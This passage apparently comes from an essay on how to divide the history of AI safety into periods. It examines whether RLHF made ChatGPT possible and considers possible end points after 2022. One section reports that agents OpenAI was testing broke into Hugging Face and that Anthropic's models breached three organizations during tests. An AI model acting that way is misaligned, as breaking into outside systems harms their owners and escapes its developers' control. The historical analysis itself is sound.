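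Nobody released a version of ChatGPT trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so both sides relied on substitutes. Christiano compared two models that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and considered the difference modest. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning only for the second, but other commenters pointed out that it had trained the first to imitate the responses that human reviewers rated highest. Both models therefore depended on human feedback, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of reinforcement learning. If "without RLHF" means without any human ratings, the comparison is weak evidence of how such a model would perform. The second model may also have had other improvements.

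Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023 and that became notorious for hostile responses. He took it as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, an "economically unviable" product. But he was relying on a guess by the writer Gwern about how Microsoft had trained it. A commenter replied that Sydney also repeated itself a lot, which earlier models trained without RLHF did not do, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

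In *What just happened?*, Ngo sides with Habryka and cites the InstructGPT research, saying that labelers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter model to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. That would be strong evidence against Christiano, because a model trained with reinforcement learning would have beaten one over a hundred times larger that was trained to imitate. But Ouyang and colleagues describe the larger model as GPT-3 without any of this fine-tuning. Their result shows that the three steps together were very effective, which Christiano doesn't deny.

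The same paper offers a better comparison for this argument. Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses 73% of the time over those of a baseline, which their methods section identifies as the large model with supervised fine-tuning only. Supervised fine-tuning alone also produced better responses than GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt. Imitation therefore gave OpenAI part of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added a clear further gain, so "nearly as well" seems to overstate what imitation achieved.

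Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, offers more persuasive support for Ngo's view. He had not expected RLHF to work on Sparrow, DeepMind's experimental chatbot, because it seemed too easy, but he later concluded that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." He said this with hindsight, after ChatGPT's success, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the importance of a rival's method.

A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that the two sides could be reconciled if RLHF improves a model's good responses modestly but does more to reduce how often it gives terrible ones. Average preferences would mostly not reflect the drop in terrible responses, though it would matter a great deal to a company about to release a chatbot to millions of strangers. This is only a guess, but it fits both Christiano's impression of the two developer models and Hassabis's experience.

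The disagreement about consequences narrowed too. Habryka had estimated that ChatGPT led to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which Christiano at first called unreasonable. When Habryka explained that he meant $10 billion out of an annual total of $200 to $500 billion, Christiano said he could probably agree. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence by one to four weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Both delays are short compared with the periods historians use. Habryka was more worried that ChatGPT would bring in large, less careful companies, an effect that can't be measured in weeks of delay.

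### A new audience for existing methods

Separating the history of research from the history of its reception resolves part of the argument over 2022. ChatGPT's release began a rapid change in the public and in government, but it came late in the development of research methods, five years after the first RLHF results and about two years after Christiano's team thought it had a version ready for production. Burden et al. divide the history by method, so they have no reason to start a new era in 2022. A scheme based on audience does have a reason to, and this doesn't contradict theirs.

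Some of the people who worked in the new institutes had been in the field for years before the break. Irving, whose team had completed OpenAI's first RLHF project with language models, later joined the British institute, and Christiano also left the technical laboratories for government.

The distinction doesn't settle how much safety researchers created their own new audience. If Ngo is right about RLHF, people who wanted to make AI safer supplied a necessary part of the product that started the race, and a history of reception has to count their research as a cause. If Christiano is right, the public would have taken notice of AI at about the same time without RLHF. The evidence favours a middle position, in which RLHF made it easier for a company to release a chatbot, but the chatbot's abilities and the public's surprise came mostly from the underlying model.

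### Candidates for the end of the period

As of early October 2026, Rice and Naik's last period is still dated "Late 2022 onward", and Ngo has not given his third wave an end date. A reader of Ngo's retrospective proposed the closest thing to a later boundary, a "late game" that begins when a pledge by the three leading companies could no longer stop a race. Several events since 2025 could mark the end of the period, depending on the criterion.

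In February 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and in June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Timeline of AI safety* is the scheme that ought to count these changes as a sign that the current period has ended, since it uses SIAI's change of name to help mark the start of an earlier period. The changes would also reverse one of its signs of the current period, the growth of government interest in safety.

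The comparison with SIAI is a reason for caution, though, because most of the changes that mattered then happened elsewhere. The new names in 2025 show that both governments no longer wanted "safety" in their institutes' names, but not that the staff stopped doing safety work. The British institute has continued to test new models for dangerous abilities. 2025 is therefore a good date for the loss of official support for the word, but a poor one for a change in the work itself.

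In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its scaling policy the promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A historian who dates periods by company policies could treat this as the end of an experiment that began in 2023. That reading would also fit Ngo's retrospective, where the criterion is whether people let others hold them to their stated reasons. In *What just happened?*, he asks people to state publicly what their decisions depend on and to say so when they change their minds. Openly publishing a policy change partly meets that standard, even if the new policy is weaker. However, this was one company's decision, and the company kept the rest of its policy in rewritten form, so other companies would need to make similar decisions for it to mark a period.

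**AI agents get into outside systems.** In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. These incidents are most clearly relevant to Nicky Case's division by technology, because each of her eras pairs a kind of AI with a kind of safety problem. Chatbots mainly cause harm through what people do with their answers, whereas an agent can act on other people's computers without anyone choosing the harmful step.

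Burden et al. could also count these incidents, because accidents outside the laboratory would be a new kind of evidence. Investigating them would require methods like those engineers use after an aeroplane crash. Nancy Leveson's work on system safety, which the online textbook places among the field's roots before 2016, would become central to the new period. But a few months of incidents aren't enough to show that researchers have changed how they work.

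After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. These pauses would be most relevant to Krueger's scheme, in which AI researchers accept alignment as a technical problem in the last stage. A developer that stops work because it can't control its own systems has gone further than accepting that the problem exists. But it could do so without accepting the argument about extinction, because damage to other companies' computers is reason enough to stop. The September pause is also too recent to judge. If it ends after a few weeks and competition continues as before, it won't mark a break between periods.

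**AI systems do alignment research.** This is the best candidate under Burden et al.'s criterion, because it changes who or what does the research. Its starting date is also the hardest to determine. Ngo describes Anthropic as pushing hard over the past year to automate alignment research, but the company had been giving parts of that work to AI systems for much longer. In its Constitutional AI paper of December 2022, it replaced human feedback on harmful responses with feedback from an AI system. Later it used models to write tests and to look for other models' weaknesses. Ngo objects that a system good at alignment research will also be good at making AI more capable. If so, a period of automated safety research might be hard to distinguish from a period of automated AI research in general.

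**The field turns to the public.** In the spring of 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a field that had long worked through private meetings and technical blog posts and was now trying to persuade ordinary people. Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders in February, and Soares spoke at a protest march against the AI race in March. In the division from Ngo's talk, this would be part of the third wave, which is already about influence on the outside world. A history divided by whom the field has to persuade could start a new period here, because few safety researchers had previously tried to organize the public, though it had been watching since 2022.

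There is little evidence of a mass movement so far. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended the protest, and Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI. Some people in the field don't want a movement. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement would drop existential risk in favour of more popular causes, such as stopping data centres. The article exaggerates the break by saying that the leading figures had treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades. Until 2013 SIAI ran public conferences and described part of its work as movement-building.

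None of these candidates yet justifies saying that the period has ended. The renaming of the institutes is old enough to assess, but it is stronger evidence about governments than about the field. The events of 2026 may turn out to matter more, depending on whether people in 2028 have different jobs, methods or opponents because of them.

### How a later boundary would change 2022

People living in 1925 could not have called their time the interwar period, because the name depends on the second war as much as the first. It also reduces twenty years of history to a gap between the wars. Whoever proposes an end to the post-ChatGPT period will probably want to rename it in the same way.

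Where historians end the period will also change what seems important about 2022. If they end it in 2025, when the two governments renamed their institutes, its central event would be the Bletchley summit, and ChatGPT would be the background to about two years of official enthusiasm for AI safety.

If the period that began with ChatGPT ended with the agent incidents of 2026, the years after 2022 were a time when people mostly used AI for conversation. ChatGPT would be the best-known product of a passing stage, and WebGPT would look more like the systems that followed. OpenAI had left out web browsing to make a usable chatbot, but systems that act on the internet caused the 2026 incidents.

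A boundary based on automated research could also fall in late 2022, but it would be marked by Anthropic's paper "Constitutional AI" instead of ChatGPT. The paper, which came out about two weeks after ChatGPT and probably got little notice outside the field, described using AI to replace some of the people who ranked a model's responses. RLHF would then be remembered as a method that still needed 40 people to do that ranking.
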